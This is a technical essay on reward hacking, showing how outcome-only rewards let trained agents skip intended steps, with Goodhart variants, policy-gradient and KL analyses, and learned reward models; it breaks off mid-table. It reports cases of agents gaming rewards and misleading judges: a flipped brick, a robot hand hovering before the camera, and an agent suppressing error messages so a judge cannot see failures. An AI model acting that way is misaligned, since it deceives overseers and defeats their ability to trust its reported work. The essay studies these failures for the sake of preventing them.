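# Rewards That Score Outcomes but Not the Intended Steps

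## Rewards, proxies and Goodhart's law

Reinforcement learning trains a computer system by trial and error. The system attempts a task, a reward function gives the attempt a numerical score, and a training algorithm adjusts the system so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more frequent. Designers often use an outcome reward, which scores only the end result, such as whether the final answer to a mathematics problem is correct. They usually also intend the system to reach that result in a particular way, perhaps through a plan or a division of labour among several programs. An outcome reward does not score these intended steps, so a system can earn full reward while skipping them.

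### The flipped brick

In *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, Popov, Heess and colleagues (2017) trained a simulated robot arm to pick a Lego Duplo brick off a table and stack it on a second brick. Each attempt lasted 150 steps, or 7.5 seconds. The arm learned nothing when the reward was 1 for a finished stack and 0 for everything else, because random movement almost never ends in a stack. So the group added intermediate rewards of 0.125 for bringing the fingers close to the first brick and 0.25 for grasping it.

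The group used height to test for a grasp, reasoning that a brick at least 3 cm above the table must be in the gripper. But one version of the grasping reward measured height from the wrong point on the brick, and the arm collected the reward by flipping the brick over. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, identify that point as the brick's bottom face, which a flip lifts off the table. Their wording suggests that the reward grew with height, but Krakovna later corrected this in a comment under *Specification gaming*, saying that the arm received a fixed amount once the bottom face passed 3 cm. Placing the brick upside down on top of the other one would have been harder and would have earned no more for the grasp.

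So the fault was in an intermediate reward, and the reward for the finished stack was sound. Although the grasping reward was for a single step, it had the same weakness as an outcome reward, because it depended on where the brick ended up and not on what the fingers had done.

### Agents, policies and returns

The agent is the learner that acts, here the program that drives the arm. At each step it receives the current state (joint angles, positions of the bricks) and chooses an action (a velocity for each joint). Its policy is the rule by which it chooses. One attempt produces a trajectory, the full sequence of states and actions s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁ and so on. The reward function R gives a number for each state and action, and the return G adds these numbers up over the trajectory:

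G = R(s₀, a₀) + γR(s₁, a₁) + γ²R(s₂, a₂) + …

The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.99, a reward that arrives 100 steps later keeps about 37 per cent of its value. Training searches for a policy with a high expected return, which is the average return over the trajectories the policy produces. An outcome reward is the special case in which R is zero until the end of the trajectory.

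These terms distinguish three situations that look alike from outside. The first is indifference, where the intended route and another route earn the same reward. On the grasping reward alone, flipping the brick and lifting it both earned 0.25. The second is a shortcut preference, where the shortcut earns more. Krakovna and colleagues describe a boat-racing agent whose designers added a reward for hitting green blocks along the course, after which going in circles through the same blocks earned more than finishing the race. The third is a local optimum, where the intended route would earn the most but training fails to reach it. The brick task partly fits this case too. Holding the brick in its flipped position could earn at most 37.5 from the grasping reward over 150 steps, before discounting, while Popov and colleagues report returns above 100 for arms that stacked reliably, so an arm that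 only flipped the brick earned less than it could have by stacking.

### Goodhart's law

Nobody can write down everything they want from a robot as a formula, so the reward function is usually a proxy, a measurable quantity that training optimises instead. The British economist Charles Goodhart wrote in 1975, about monetary policy, that a pattern found in past data "will tend to collapse" when people start using it for control. The popular version of Goodhart's law is "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure".

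A proxy normally looks good when the designer picks it. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) include this in their definition of reward hacking in *Correlated Proxies*. The proxy must correlate with the true objective under some ordinary "base" behaviour, and optimising it must leave the true objective worse off than the base behaviour did. In one of their examples, a traffic simulator, a few self-driving cars move among human drivers. Average speed is a reasonable proxy for short commutes as long as everyone drives normally, but training the cars on speed broke the correlation and made commuting worse than before. They found the same pattern in simulations of pandemic control and blood glucose regulation, and in a language model trained on human feedback.

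*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) measures how often optimising a proxy first raises and then lowers the true reward. The researchers generated small artificial decision problems and drew two random reward functions for each. They took one as the true objective and blended the two in varying proportions to make proxies. As they optimised each proxy harder, the true reward rose and then fell in 19.3 per cent of the experiments. In their explanation, the behaviours open to an agent form a bounded region. Inside the region, a step towards more proxy reward also brings more true reward, provided the directions that increase the two rewards are less than 90 degrees apart. At the edge, the agent has to follow the boundary, and the new direction may reduce the true reward. The 19.3 per cent figure is weak evidence about real systems, since designers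 do not pick their proxies at random and the test problems were tiny, but the result shows that the drop can occur without a clever strategy on the agent's part.

In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) distinguish a weak form of the law, in which further optimisation of the measure is useless for the goal, from a strong form, in which it harms the goal. They prove that the form depends on the tail of the distribution of discrepancies between measure and goal. Long tails, which make very large discrepancies more likely, favour the strong form.

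In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) divide the law into four variants by mechanism. In the regressional variant, selecting for a high score also selects for noise in the score; *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of drafting basketball players on height alone. In the extremal variant, optimisation moves into a region where the old relationship between measure and goal no longer holds, as when a wind gauge reads too low in winds beyond its design limit. In the causal variant, someone raises the measure in a way that does not advance the goal, as when a teacher alters test scores without improving what students learn. In the adversarial variant, a second party with aims of its own exploits the measure. The standard example is a possibly apocryphal story that the authorities in colonial India paid for dead cobras and some people bred cobras to kill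 for the reward.

The causal variant of Goodhart's law fits outcome rewards best. Careful reasoning tends to produce right answers, so a teacher who sees a page of them can usually infer that some reasoning took place. But training pushes up the number of right answers by any available means, which can include remembered answer patterns as well as careful reasoning. Once a model uses remembered patterns, a right answer is no longer good evidence of careful reasoning. Learned reward models can fail in a similar way. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) describes a hypothetical case in which informative answers also tend to be long. A reward model that has learned to treat length as a sign of quality will then favour longer answers that are no better.

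The fit is imperfect because the variants often occur together, as Manheim and Garrabrant stress, and because hard training also pushes systems into unusual states, which is the extremal pattern. More importantly, training on the result can lead a system to skip the intended steps only if it can reach the result without them. If it can't, training on the result reinforces the steps. Popov and colleagues believed they had such a case when they took 3 cm of height as proof of a grasp.

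### Hierarchies, teams and checkable answers

Some systems have more structure to lose than others, and a hierarchical agent has a lot. Its upper level, the manager, sets a subgoal or picks a skill, and its lower level, the worker, chooses the basic actions that carry it out. A flat agent makes a new choice at every step, whereas in a hierarchy, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains, one decision can last for many steps. The usual building block is the option, a sub-policy that runs until its own stopping rule ends it. If a controller acts every 0.03 seconds, ten seconds of movement take more than 300 choices, but a manager whose options last 50 steps each makes only seven. The design is attractive because it shortens the manager's sequence of decisions. However, a reward for the finished task does not depend on which level made the decisions. Developers now build similar hierarchies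 out of language models, in which an orchestrator divides a job among other model instances, called subagents.

In a cooperative team, several agents act at the same time, each with a partial view of the world, and all receive the same reward. *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) sets out the standard formal model, the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, in which the reward depends on the state of the world and all the agents' actions together. Because the reward is shared, it is hard to tell which agent or action contributed to a result, a problem known as credit assignment. Credit assignment is harder in teams because each agent influences the environment and, as *Preference-Guided Cooperation in Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out, the other agents' learning.

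Reinforcement learning on checkable answers trains language models on problems whose solutions a program can verify. The model writes out some reasoning and then an answer. A checker compares the answer with the known one or, for code, runs tests on it, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely, including their reasoning. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* that this kind of reward does not deserve its reputation for being hard to game. The reputation comes from the checker's use of a fixed rule, but they argue that the check, though objective, is narrow. A rigorous deduction and a guess with invented reasoning receive the same score if both end in the right answer. They also make the stronger claim that training will push models towards guessing because high scores are easier to get that way. The equal score follows from how the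 checker works, but the push towards guessing is a hypothesis about which route is easier, and it could well hold for some problems and fail for others.

Reward tampering and goal misgeneralisation are easy to confuse with this problem. In reward tampering, the agent interferes with the process that produces the reward, for instance by overwriting the stored reward function. An agent can skip the intended steps without doing this. In goal misgeneralisation, the reward is correct, but the system still learns a wrong goal that scores well in training and leads to the wrong behaviour in new situations.

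### Why the steps might matter

If the result is all anyone wants, and the reward measures it accurately, the reward is not a proxy and Goodhart's law does not apply. Whether skipping a step matters depends on why the designer wanted that step.

Designers often want a step because it helps achieve the outcome. Popov and colleagues observe that stacking a brick depends on having picked it up sensibly, and some of their robot arms learned grasps that earned the grasping reward but didn't help with stacking. When a step is wanted for this reason, an agent that skips it and succeeds just as reliably has lost nothing, and may have found a better method. Krakovna and colleagues put the flipped brick on the same spectrum as Move 37, which the Go program AlphaGo played against the champion Lee Sedol and which surprised human experts but turned out to be pivotal. They concede that they have no objective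 way to tell the two kinds of surprise apart.

Steps can also make the work checkable, because a reader can verify an answer by following a sound derivation but has to take a lucky guess on trust. The end product may not show which steps were taken. *The Compliance Gap* (2026) considers a model that announces it will read each file individually. It might then open the files one by one or load them all in a single batch, and the announcement would be the same in both cases. Nine human raters who saw only the text could not reliably tell which had happened. A log of the model's actions would distinguish the two cases, but a reward computed from the text cannot.

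Sometimes the steps matter in themselves. A self-driving car should arrive on time, but Laidlaw and colleagues also list passenger comfort and compliance with traffic laws among the things its reward would have to capture. If the reward measured only arrival time, a car could score well by running red lights. Similarly, in another of Krakovna and colleagues' examples, a student copies a classmate's homework and gets the right answers without the learning that the homework was for. Marking the answers more accurately would not help, because they are already correct.

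## Why a reward on end results leaves the steps open

To generalize the homework example, split each attempt into its steps z and its result y. An outcome reward is a function of y alone, f(y). The designer also cares about the steps, so the attempt is worth f(y) + g(z) to the designer. The term g(z) is the extra value of taking those steps, and it is not part of the training reward.

### Three ways to lose the intended steps

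How training shapes the steps depends on how well they produce results. Let F(z) be the expected reward of an agent that follows the route z, accounting for how often the route succeeds and how long it takes. Suppose the designer intends the route z*, and an alternative z′ has a lower g. Indifference means F(z*) = F(z′). A shortcut preference means F(z′) is greater than F(z*). In a local optimum, F(z*) is greater than F for every alternative, but the trained agent still follows z′.

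A designer who can force the agent along the intended route can measure F(z*) and find out which case applies. This matters because more training may get an agent out of a local optimum, but under a shortcut preference it removes the intended route more thoroughly. Under indifference, the effect of more training depends on details of the training algorithm unrelated to the task.

Discounting can turn a near tie into a strong shortcut preference. Suppose the intended route succeeds 90 per cent of the time and takes 10 steps, while a shortcut succeeds 92 per cent of the time and takes 4. A success earns 1. Without discounting the two routes are worth 0.90 and 0.92, and a designer who puts even a small value on the steps would choose the intended one. With a discount factor of 0.95 the values are:

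intended route: 0.90 × 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.54

shortcut: 0.92 × 0.95⁴ ≈ 0.75

Most of the gap in value between the two routes comes from their difference in length. Even if the intended route never failed, it would be worth only 0.60. The shortcut would remain more valuable than the actual intended route until the shortcut's success rate dropped to about 66 per cent. The discount factor reduces the value of the reward with every extra step, and planning, checking or consulting another agent usually adds steps.

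### What breaks a tie

When a reward scores several routes equally, it gives no reason to prefer one, but training still has to produce a particular policy. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) describes this problem for a checker that gives 1 to valid outputs and 0 to the rest. Every policy that produces only valid outputs earns the maximum reward, whether it spreads its attempts over thousands of valid outputs or repeats a single one.

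A very small example is enough to show how training picks among such policies. Let the policy make one choice among the shortcut, the intended route and a failing route. It holds a preference θ for each, and a softmax function turns the preferences into probabilities:

πᵢ = exp(θᵢ) / Z, where Z = exp(θ₁) + exp(θ₂) + exp(θ₃)

Training by policy gradient adjusts each preference in proportion to its effect on the expected reward J. *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (Mei, Xiao and colleagues, 2020) gives the exact gradient for a softmax policy as πᵢ(rᵢ − J), where πᵢ is the probability of choice i and rᵢ is its reward. With the starting probabilities below, J is 0.7.

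| Choice | Probability | Reward | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15 |
| Intended route | 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06 |
| Failure | 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 × (−0.7) = −0.21 |

The preference for the shortcut grows two and a half times as fast as the preference for the intended route, although both earn a reward of 1. The formula multiplies each update by the route's current probability, so the more likely route gains more.

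To see where this leads, let the training steps become infinitely small, which gives a smooth process called gradient flow. Both successful routes have a reward of 1, so for each of them

dθᵢ/dt = (exp(θᵢ) / Z)(1 − J)

Multiplying both sides by exp(−θᵢ) gives

exp(−θᵢ) dθᵢ/dt = (1 − J) / Z

The left-hand side is the rate at which exp(−θᵢ) falls, and the right-hand side is the same for both routes. So exp(−θ₁) and exp(−θ₂) fall at the same rate, and the difference between them never changes. If the preferences start as the logarithms of the starting probabilities, exp(−θ₁) starts at 2 and exp(−θ₂) starts at 5, so exp(−θ₁) − exp(−θ₂) stays at −3 throughout training.

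This fixed difference limits how high θ₂, the parameter for the intended route, can rise. Since exp(−θ₁) is always positive, exp(−θ₂) can never fall below 3, so θ₂ can never rise above −ln 3, or about −1.10. The three gradients add up to zero, so as θ₃ falls without limit, the sum θ₁ + θ₂ must rise without limit. Because θ₂ is bounded above, θ₁ must rise without limit, so the shortcut's probability tends to 1 and the intended route's to 0.

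The intended route's share declines slowly. It first rises from 20 to about 20.5 per cent, as both successful routes replace failures. By the time failures are down to 1 per cent, the shortcut accounts for 90 per cent of attempts and the intended route for 9 per cent. After that the shares change very slowly, because the factor 1 − J is the failure rate, which is now small. If training time is the number of updates multiplied by the learning rate, the intended route's share takes about 59 units to fall to 9 per cent and about 6,000 to fall to 1 per cent.

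*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (Sinha, Elango and Liu, 2026) derives the same dynamics for policies that choose among end results. It concludes that collapse onto a few results is inevitable, exponentially fast and independent of the optimisation algorithm. For tied routes, the last two claims are too strong. Exponential growth needs a constant rᵢ − J, but here that term shrinks along with the failure rate, and the ratio of shortcut to intended route grows only with the square root of training time. The algorithm also matters, because the natural policy gradient, another standard method, changes each preference in proportion to rᵢ − J without multiplying by the probability, so two tied routes keep their ratio exactly.

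Language models make many choices per attempt and share parameters among them, so the three-way example is at best a rough guide to their behaviour. *Echo Chamber* (2025) offers a partial check. Models of 150 million parameters learned from two collections of worked mathematics solutions with different formats, TinyGSM and OpenMathInstruct1, and then went through reinforcement learning. One format took over each time, but it was not always the one that was more common at the start. In one run, the models switched to the rarer TinyGSM format within the first pass over the data. That format was also more accurate, so the two did not earn equal reward. With twice as much OpenMathInstruct1 in the earlier training, the models settled on that format instead and ended up less accurate. A large enough head start therefore seems able to outweigh a difference in reward.

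A reasoning style can also become more common for good reasons. *Select and Improve* (2026) studied models that mixed reasoning styles and were then trained on sets in which 50, 75 or 90 per cent of the problems were of one type. Accuracy was nearly perfect in each case, and the share of forward-style reasoning closely matched the share of those problems. The paper's explanation is that training had matched each problem with the style that solved it best. An overall count of styles in the 90 per cent case would have looked like a collapse into one style.

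The multiplication by probability also explains some cases where training seems stuck in a local optimum. Mei and colleagues give an example with rewards of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1. When the best action starts at 5 per cent and the second-best at 1 per cent, training converges quickly. Swapping those probabilities makes the gradient for the second-best action more than four times that for the best one, so the policy moves towards the second-best action first. Mei and colleagues prove that training with exact gradients still reaches the best action eventually, with an error that shrinks in proportion to 1/t, so the example shows a long delay rather than a true local optimum. But real training runs have a limited budget and estimate their gradients from samples, so a long enough delay leaves the agent with the worse action, as a local optimum would.

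### A penalty for departing from a reference policy

Developers of language models often add a penalty that keeps the trained policy close to a reference policy π_ref, usually the model as it was before reinforcement learning. Training then maximises

E[f(y)] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where E[f(y)] is the expected reward, KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution departs from another, and β sets the strength of the penalty. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, start from the known solution of this problem. The best policy gives each trajectory τ a probability proportional to

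π_ref(τ) exp(f(y)/β)

Two trajectories with the same result have the same exponential factor, which cancels in the ratio of their probabilities. That ratio is therefore the same as under the reference policy, for any value of β.

In the three-way example, with the starting policy as the reference, the penalty keeps the shortcut and the intended route at that policy's ratio of 5 to 2. A β of about 0.27 brings failures down to 1 per cent, with the shortcut taking 71 per cent of attempts and the intended route 28 per cent. Without the penalty, the shares at the same failure rate were 90 and 9 per cent.

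The penalty for moving away from the reference model gives no advantage to the intended route. If the reference model takes that route in one success out of a thousand, so does the best policy under the penalty. As GX-Chen and colleagues point out, lowering β, the penalty's weight, does not raise the relative share of a rare solution whose reward is no higher than the others'.

The protection also breaks down quickly once the rewards differ. With no discounting, the two routes with success rates of 90 and 92 per cent differ by 0.02 in expected reward. If chance decides the result after the agent has picked a route, this gap multiplies the ratio of the better route's probability to the other's by exp(0.02/β). A ratio of 5 to 2 becomes about 18 to 1 when β is 0.01, and more than a billion to one when β is 0.001, which GX-Chen and colleagues describe as a commonly used value.

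In *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, Huang, Xu and Li (2026) prove a similar result for strategies, which they define as groups of trajectories that training tends to strengthen or weaken together. If the best strategy's lead over the second-best is large enough relative to β, the penalised optimum puts nearly all its probability on the best one. They also trained Qwen and Phi language models with five methods, two of which included a similar penalty. Accuracy eventually fell abruptly with all five methods, which Huang and colleagues attribute to the loss of alternative strategies.

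Even for exact ties, the formula describes a policy that the model may be unable to represent. Dymetman illustrates this with sequences of three tokens drawn from a vocabulary of three, where a sequence is valid if its first and last tokens match. The policy picks each token based only on the one before it, so it has no access to the first token when it picks the last. The ideal policy would spread its probability over all nine valid sequences and give about 49 per cent to the six whose middle token differs from the other two. The restricted policy cannot do this without also producing many invalid sequences. At β = 0.2 the trained policy put 97 per cent of its probability on the three sequences that repeat one token, and at β = 0.1 it put 97 per cent on a single sequence. The weaker penalty made validity count for more, and the policy could most easily produce valid sequences by giving up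 variety. Dymetman presents this as an illustration, not a proof about large models. He also notes that some recent work recommends dropping the penalty, which would remove what protection there is.

Three of these groups propose ways to keep more variety, but none of their methods favours the intended route over other successful ones. GX-Chen and colleagues raise the reward of rarer good answers so that all good answers are equally likely in the optimum. This would help a rare intended route, but it would help every other rare route to a good answer just as much. Sinha and colleagues divide the reward by the frequency of the end result. If a problem has only one correct answer, this division treats all the routes to it alike. Huang and colleagues also address how the model reaches an answer. A second language model lists several solution methods for each training problem, the model being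 trained attempts the problem with each of them, and an extra term in the training objective keeps any one method from dominating. This would protect an intended method on the list, but no more than the others.

### When a reward counts as hackable

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, give a formal test for whether a proxy is safe to optimise. Let J₁(π) be the expected return of a policy under the true reward and J₂(π) its expected return under the proxy. The pair is hackable if there are two policies π and π′ such that

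J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

In words, moving from π′ to π raises the proxy reward and lowers the true reward. If two policies have equal proxy reward but different true reward, that pair gives no evidence of hackability.

Even under pure indifference, an outcome reward can favour the shortcut if the shortcut succeeds slightly more often than the intended route. In the three-way example, suppose the intended steps are worth 0.5, so the true values are 1.5 for the intended route, 1 for the shortcut and 0 for failure. A policy that takes the intended route 99 per cent of the time and fails otherwise earns an average reward of 0.99 and has an average true value of 1.485. A policy that always takes the shortcut earns a reward of 1 and has a true value of 1. Switching from the first policy to the second raises the reward by 0.01 but lowers the true value by almost a third.

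Skalse and colleagues prove that a proxy can be unhackable only if it ranks all policies as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards is the same for every policy. This result applies to the set of all policies, including those that choose at random. The argument is simplest when an agent can flip a biased coin at the start to choose a plan and then stick to it. If a pair of non-constant rewards is unhackable, some policy is best under both and some policy is worst under both. Choosing between these two policies by a coin flip can produce any score in between, depending on the coin's bias. Any other policy π therefore scores the same as one such mixture under the true reward and the same as some mixture under the proxy. If the two mixtures differed, a third mixture between them would beat π on one reward and lose to it on the other, which would make the pair hackable. So the mixtures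 must be identical, and the two rewards must rank all policies alike. An outcome reward cannot match the true reward's ranking if the designer values one route to a result above another.

Restricting the policies helps only in special cases. If the agent's only policies are to always succeed by the intended route, always take the shortcut or always fail, the three-way example has no reversal, and the outcome reward is what Skalse and colleagues call a simplification of the true one. They also describe a cleaning robot that either cleans a room or does not, for an owner who values the attic, bedroom and kitchen equally. Rewarding the robot for the attic and bedroom is safe, but rewarding it for the attic alone ranks a clean attic above a clean bedroom and kitchen together. Roughly, the omitted items together must not outweigh any single item that the reward includes. For an outcome reward,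 the steps must therefore matter less than the smallest difference in expected reward between policies, which is 0.02 for the undiscounted routes with success rates of 90 and 92 per cent.

Unlike some other restrictions, keeping the agent near a reference policy does not work. In a companion post, *Defining and Characterising Reward Hacking*, Skalse explains that the theorem applies to any set of policies with some volume, including the set of all policies close enough to a given reference policy.

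Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is strict. It counts reversals that training would be very unlikely to reach, and a hackable reward may never lead to hacking in practice. Laidlaw and colleagues call the definition clearly too restrictive, and their own test, a comparison with the base behaviour, can classify lost steps differently. In the three-way example with steps worth 0.5, the starting policy has a true value of 0.8, and unpenalised training raises it to 1.0 while the intended route disappears. By the definition in *Correlated Proxies*, this is not reward hacking, because the higher success rate more than makes up for the lost steps. It would count as reward hacking only if the steps were worth more than 1.5, one and a half times the value of the result.

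### Angles and early stopping

Karwowski and colleagues give a geometric account of how much true value is lost and when. They represent a policy by its occupancy measure, a list of how often it takes each action in each state, with later steps discounted. The expected return is the sum of these frequencies, each multiplied by its reward. A reward function is therefore a direction in the space of occupancy measures, and the angle θ between two directions measures how much the rewards disagree. Before measuring the angle, they remove the part of each reward that doesn't affect how policies rank, so adding a potential-based shaping term leaves the angle at zero. In the three-way example, the occupancy measure is the three probabilities, so the possible policies form a triangle. The angle between f(y) and f(y) + g(z) is about 19 degrees when the steps are worth 0.5.

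Each time the policy meets an edge of the region and has to turn, it gains less proxy reward per unit of distance. Karwowski and colleagues turn this into a stopping rule for a designer who does not know the true reward but can put an upper limit θ on the angle between it and the proxy. Training should stop once the gain per unit of distance falls below sin θ times the length of the proxy's direction vector, because going further would reduce at least one of the true rewards compatible with that limit.

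The rule works as intended on the three-way example. The true value climbs from 0.8 to a peak of about 1.04, then sinks back towards 1.0 as the shortcut takes over. With the limit set to 19 degrees, the rule halts training at the peak, where about 2 per cent of attempts fail. By then, the intended route has already dropped from 20 per cent of attempts to 12. The rule is designed to prevent a fall in the total value, which can rise while the intended steps disappear if successes increase fast enough.

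In tests on small artificial environments, early stopping prevented the fall in true reward every time. But because the rule guards against the worst compatible reward, it often stopped too soon for the actual one, and the average loss of true reward ranged from 10 to 44 per cent across environments. The guarantee also fails if the true angle is larger than the designer's limit. For lost steps, finding that limit means judging how much the steps matter across the agent's possible behaviour. A designer who could calculate g(z) for every attempt would do better to add it to the reward, if a reward function can express it. The rule is more useful when judging steps is possible but expensive, since Karwowski and colleagues suggest that expert judgement could be used to estimate the angle.

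### Approximation or generalisation

One objection to this geometric picture is that Goodhart's law concerns generalisation, not approximation. If a proxy is within ε of the true value everywhere, the policy that maximises the proxy falls short of the best possible true value by at most 2ε. Disasters must therefore come from proxies that fail badly in situations nobody considered when choosing them. In the cobra story, counting dead snakes was a fair measure until people began to breed them. The angle does not remove this difficulty, because it weights all states and actions equally, including those the agent has yet to visit. A designer who compared the two rewards only on ordinary behaviour could easily set the limit too low.

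The tied routes do not fit the objection, because training on them leads to no new situation. The shortcut already made up half of all attempts at the start, and the reward undervalued the intended route by 0.5 both then and later. Adding a constant of 0.25 to the reward, which changes nothing about training, brings it within 0.25 of the true value for both successful routes and for failure. The bound then limits the loss to 0.5. The best policy is worth 1.5 and training tends towards a policy worth 1.0, so the loss is as large as the bound permits. An approximation error is therefore enough to eliminate the intended steps, though the loss cannot exceed what those steps were worth.

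The objection is much stronger when the designer wanted the steps for the sake of later results. Then g(z) may be zero on the training problems, where only a correct answer matters, and the steps are valuable because they would also work on other problems. A shortcut that succeeds on 92 per cent of the training problems might succeed on very few problems of another kind. Neither the reward nor an angle estimated from the training problems would reveal this. The designer can find out only by testing the agent on problems where the shortcut and the intended route lead to different answers.

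## Reward models learned from judgements of end results

Nobody has a formula for scoring some tasks, such as writing a good summary or doing an elegant backflip. For these tasks, developers collect judgements, usually from people, and train a second model to predict them. This reward model scores the agent during training. If the judgements concern only the end result, the reward model leaves out the value of the steps, g(z), just as a hand-written outcome reward does. It also makes prediction errors, which the agent can exploit.

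### Fitting a reward to comparisons

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, showed people pairs of video clips of a simulated robot or an Atari game, each one to two seconds long, and asked which they preferred. People gave more consistent answers to this question than when they had to assign scores. To turn the answers into a reward, the group used the Bradley–Terry model, a standard formula for paired comparisons. Let R₁ and R₂ be the predicted rewards added up over the two clips. The predicted probability that a person prefers the first clip is

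P(1 preferred to 2) = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂))

If two clips have equal rewards, the model gives each a 50 per cent probability of being chosen. A lead of 1 raises the probability for the higher-reward clip to 73 per cent, and a lead of 3 raises it to 95 per cent. Training minimises the cross-entropy loss, which for each pair is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the person's choice. If the first clip leads by 1, the loss is 0.31 when the person chooses it and 1.31 when they choose the other clip, in which case training narrows or reverses the lead. A simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips from about 900 comparisons, which took a person less than an hour to make.

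The probability depends only on the difference between the two rewards. Suppose judges compare finished attempts by their results alone, and their choices follow the formula with true values f(y). Given enough comparisons and a flexible enough model, the loss is lowest when the fitted reward equals f(y) plus a constant. Judges split evenly between two attempts with the same result, so the model learns to give both the same score, however much their steps differ.

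### Fitting a reward to right and wrong answers

In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) built an outcome reward model for school mathematics. They collected GSM8K, a dataset of 8,500 word problems that take two to eight steps of arithmetic. A language model wrote 100 solutions to each training problem, and they labelled a solution correct if its final answer matched the known one. The reward model learned to predict these labels. On new problems, it picked the highest-scoring of 100 solutions, which improved accuracy about as much as making the language model 30 times larger. They note that some solutions reach the right answer through flawed reasoning and are still labelled correct.

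If c is the label, 1 or 0, and s is the predicted score, the loss is

−c log s − (1 − c) log(1 − s)

If a reward model cannot distinguish between the solutions in a group, it gives them all the same score s. The average loss over the group is lowest when s equals q, the share of those solutions with correct answers. The steps therefore affect the score only as far as they help predict whether the final answer is correct.

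Suppose half of the solutions show every calculation and 80 per cent of these are correct, while the other half are terse and only 40 per cent are correct. A reward model that cannot check arithmetic will score the two kinds at 0.8 and 0.4. If the language model then learns to show its calculations every time, without getting any better at arithmetic, its average score rises from 0.6 to 0.8 while its accuracy stays at 60 per cent. Showing the calculations predicted correctness in the original data, but it no longer does after training on the score.

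A better reward model would remove this error, but it would still not score the steps. Even a reward model that could solve every problem by itself would give 1 to each correct final answer and 0 to each wrong one, regardless of the reasoning that came before.

Cobbe and colleagues suggest that their reward model may have relied on rough signs of this kind, because it worked well even when it was much smaller than the model writing the solutions. Accuracy rose as the reward model was given more solutions to choose from, up to about 400, and then fell. They suggest that a larger pool is more likely to contain wrong solutions that fool the reward model.

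One remedy is to collect new judgements as the agent changes. When Christiano and colleagues trained a reward model only on clips from the start of training, an agent playing the video game Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, which led to very long rallies. In the example of the written-out calculations, new labels would bring the average score back down to 0.6, but they would still be labels for final answers.

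However, a reward model trained on outcomes can sometimes learn to judge the steps too. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) trained an outcome reward model on GSM8K, labelling each step according to whether the final answer was correct. The model's scores agreed more closely with human judgements of the steps than with the labels it was trained on. This is probably because a wrong step in a short arithmetic problem usually makes the final answer wrong, so partway through a solution, the best clue to the result is whether the steps so far are right.

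Uesato and colleagues also used the model to choose among 96 solutions per problem. Of the chosen solutions with correct answers, about 4.4 per cent contained a reasoning mistake, compared with 11.4 per cent under majority voting and 3.5 per cent with a process reward model trained on human step labels. These figures come from 200 problems per method and are noisy. The group also warns that the effect may be specific to this dataset. The effect should weaken wherever a wrong step often leads to a right answer.

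*Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023) gives some idea of how much such cases matter on MATH, a harder set of competition problems. Its outcome reward models were noticeably better at choosing solutions when trained on labels from a large process reward model than on labels from a check of the final answer. The paper names flawed positives, solutions that reach a correct answer through unsound reasoning, as the main weakness of the final-answer check, but adds that MATH arguably exaggerates the problem.

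### Judges who see part of the work

Human judges can also miss steps because they cannot see them. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object while people judged it on video. The hand learned to hover between the camera and the object, so it appeared to grasp the object without holding it. The team solved this by adding thick white lines to the scene, which helped the judges estimate depth.

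Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) developed a theory of such cases in *When Your AIs Deceive You*. They assume the judge sees only part of each attempt, forms a belief about what happened, and compares attempts by their average return under that belief, using the Bradley–Terry formula. A reward model fitted to these comparisons learns this average, the apparent return. If the judge sees only the result y, the apparent return is f(y) plus the average value of the steps the judge imagines led to y. An agent that reaches y without taking the intended steps therefore gets the same credit for them as an agent that took them.

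Let J be a policy's expected true return and J_obs its expected apparent return. Let E⁺ be the average amount by which the judge overestimates the policy's attempts, and E⁻ the average amount by which the judge underestimates them. Then

J_obs = J + E⁺ − E⁻

Lang and colleagues define two kinds of failure relative to a reference policy, neither of which requires the agent to intend anything. In deceptive inflation, E⁺ and J_obs are both higher than under the reference policy, so the agent looks better partly because the judge overestimates it more. In overjustification, E⁻ and J are both lower, so the agent gives up true return while making its good work easier to see.

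They prove that if each state always produces the same observation and the truly best policy does not also maximise J_obs, at least one of these failures occurs whenever training on J_obs produces a policy that is not truly the best. The proof is that the trained policy has a higher J_obs and a lower J than the truly best policy, so by the equation its E⁺ − E⁻ must be larger. Either E⁺ is higher, which is deceptive inflation, or E⁻ is lower, which is overjustification.

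In the main example, an agent installs graphics drivers and then tries to install CUDA, a software package that needs them. The agent can run the installation normally or add a command that discards error messages. The judge reads only the log. Suppose the installation succeeds half the time. The total return is 11 after a success, −4 after a visible failure, and −5 after a hidden failure, which is lower because the user dislikes hidden errors. Stopping after the drivers is worth 1. After a hidden failure, the log shows only that the drivers are in place, just as it would if the agent had stopped there. A judge who thinks the two cases equally likely values this log at (1 − 5)/2 = −2.

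| Command | Success | Failure, true | Failure, apparent | Average, true | Average, apparent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log errors | 11 | −4 | −4 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
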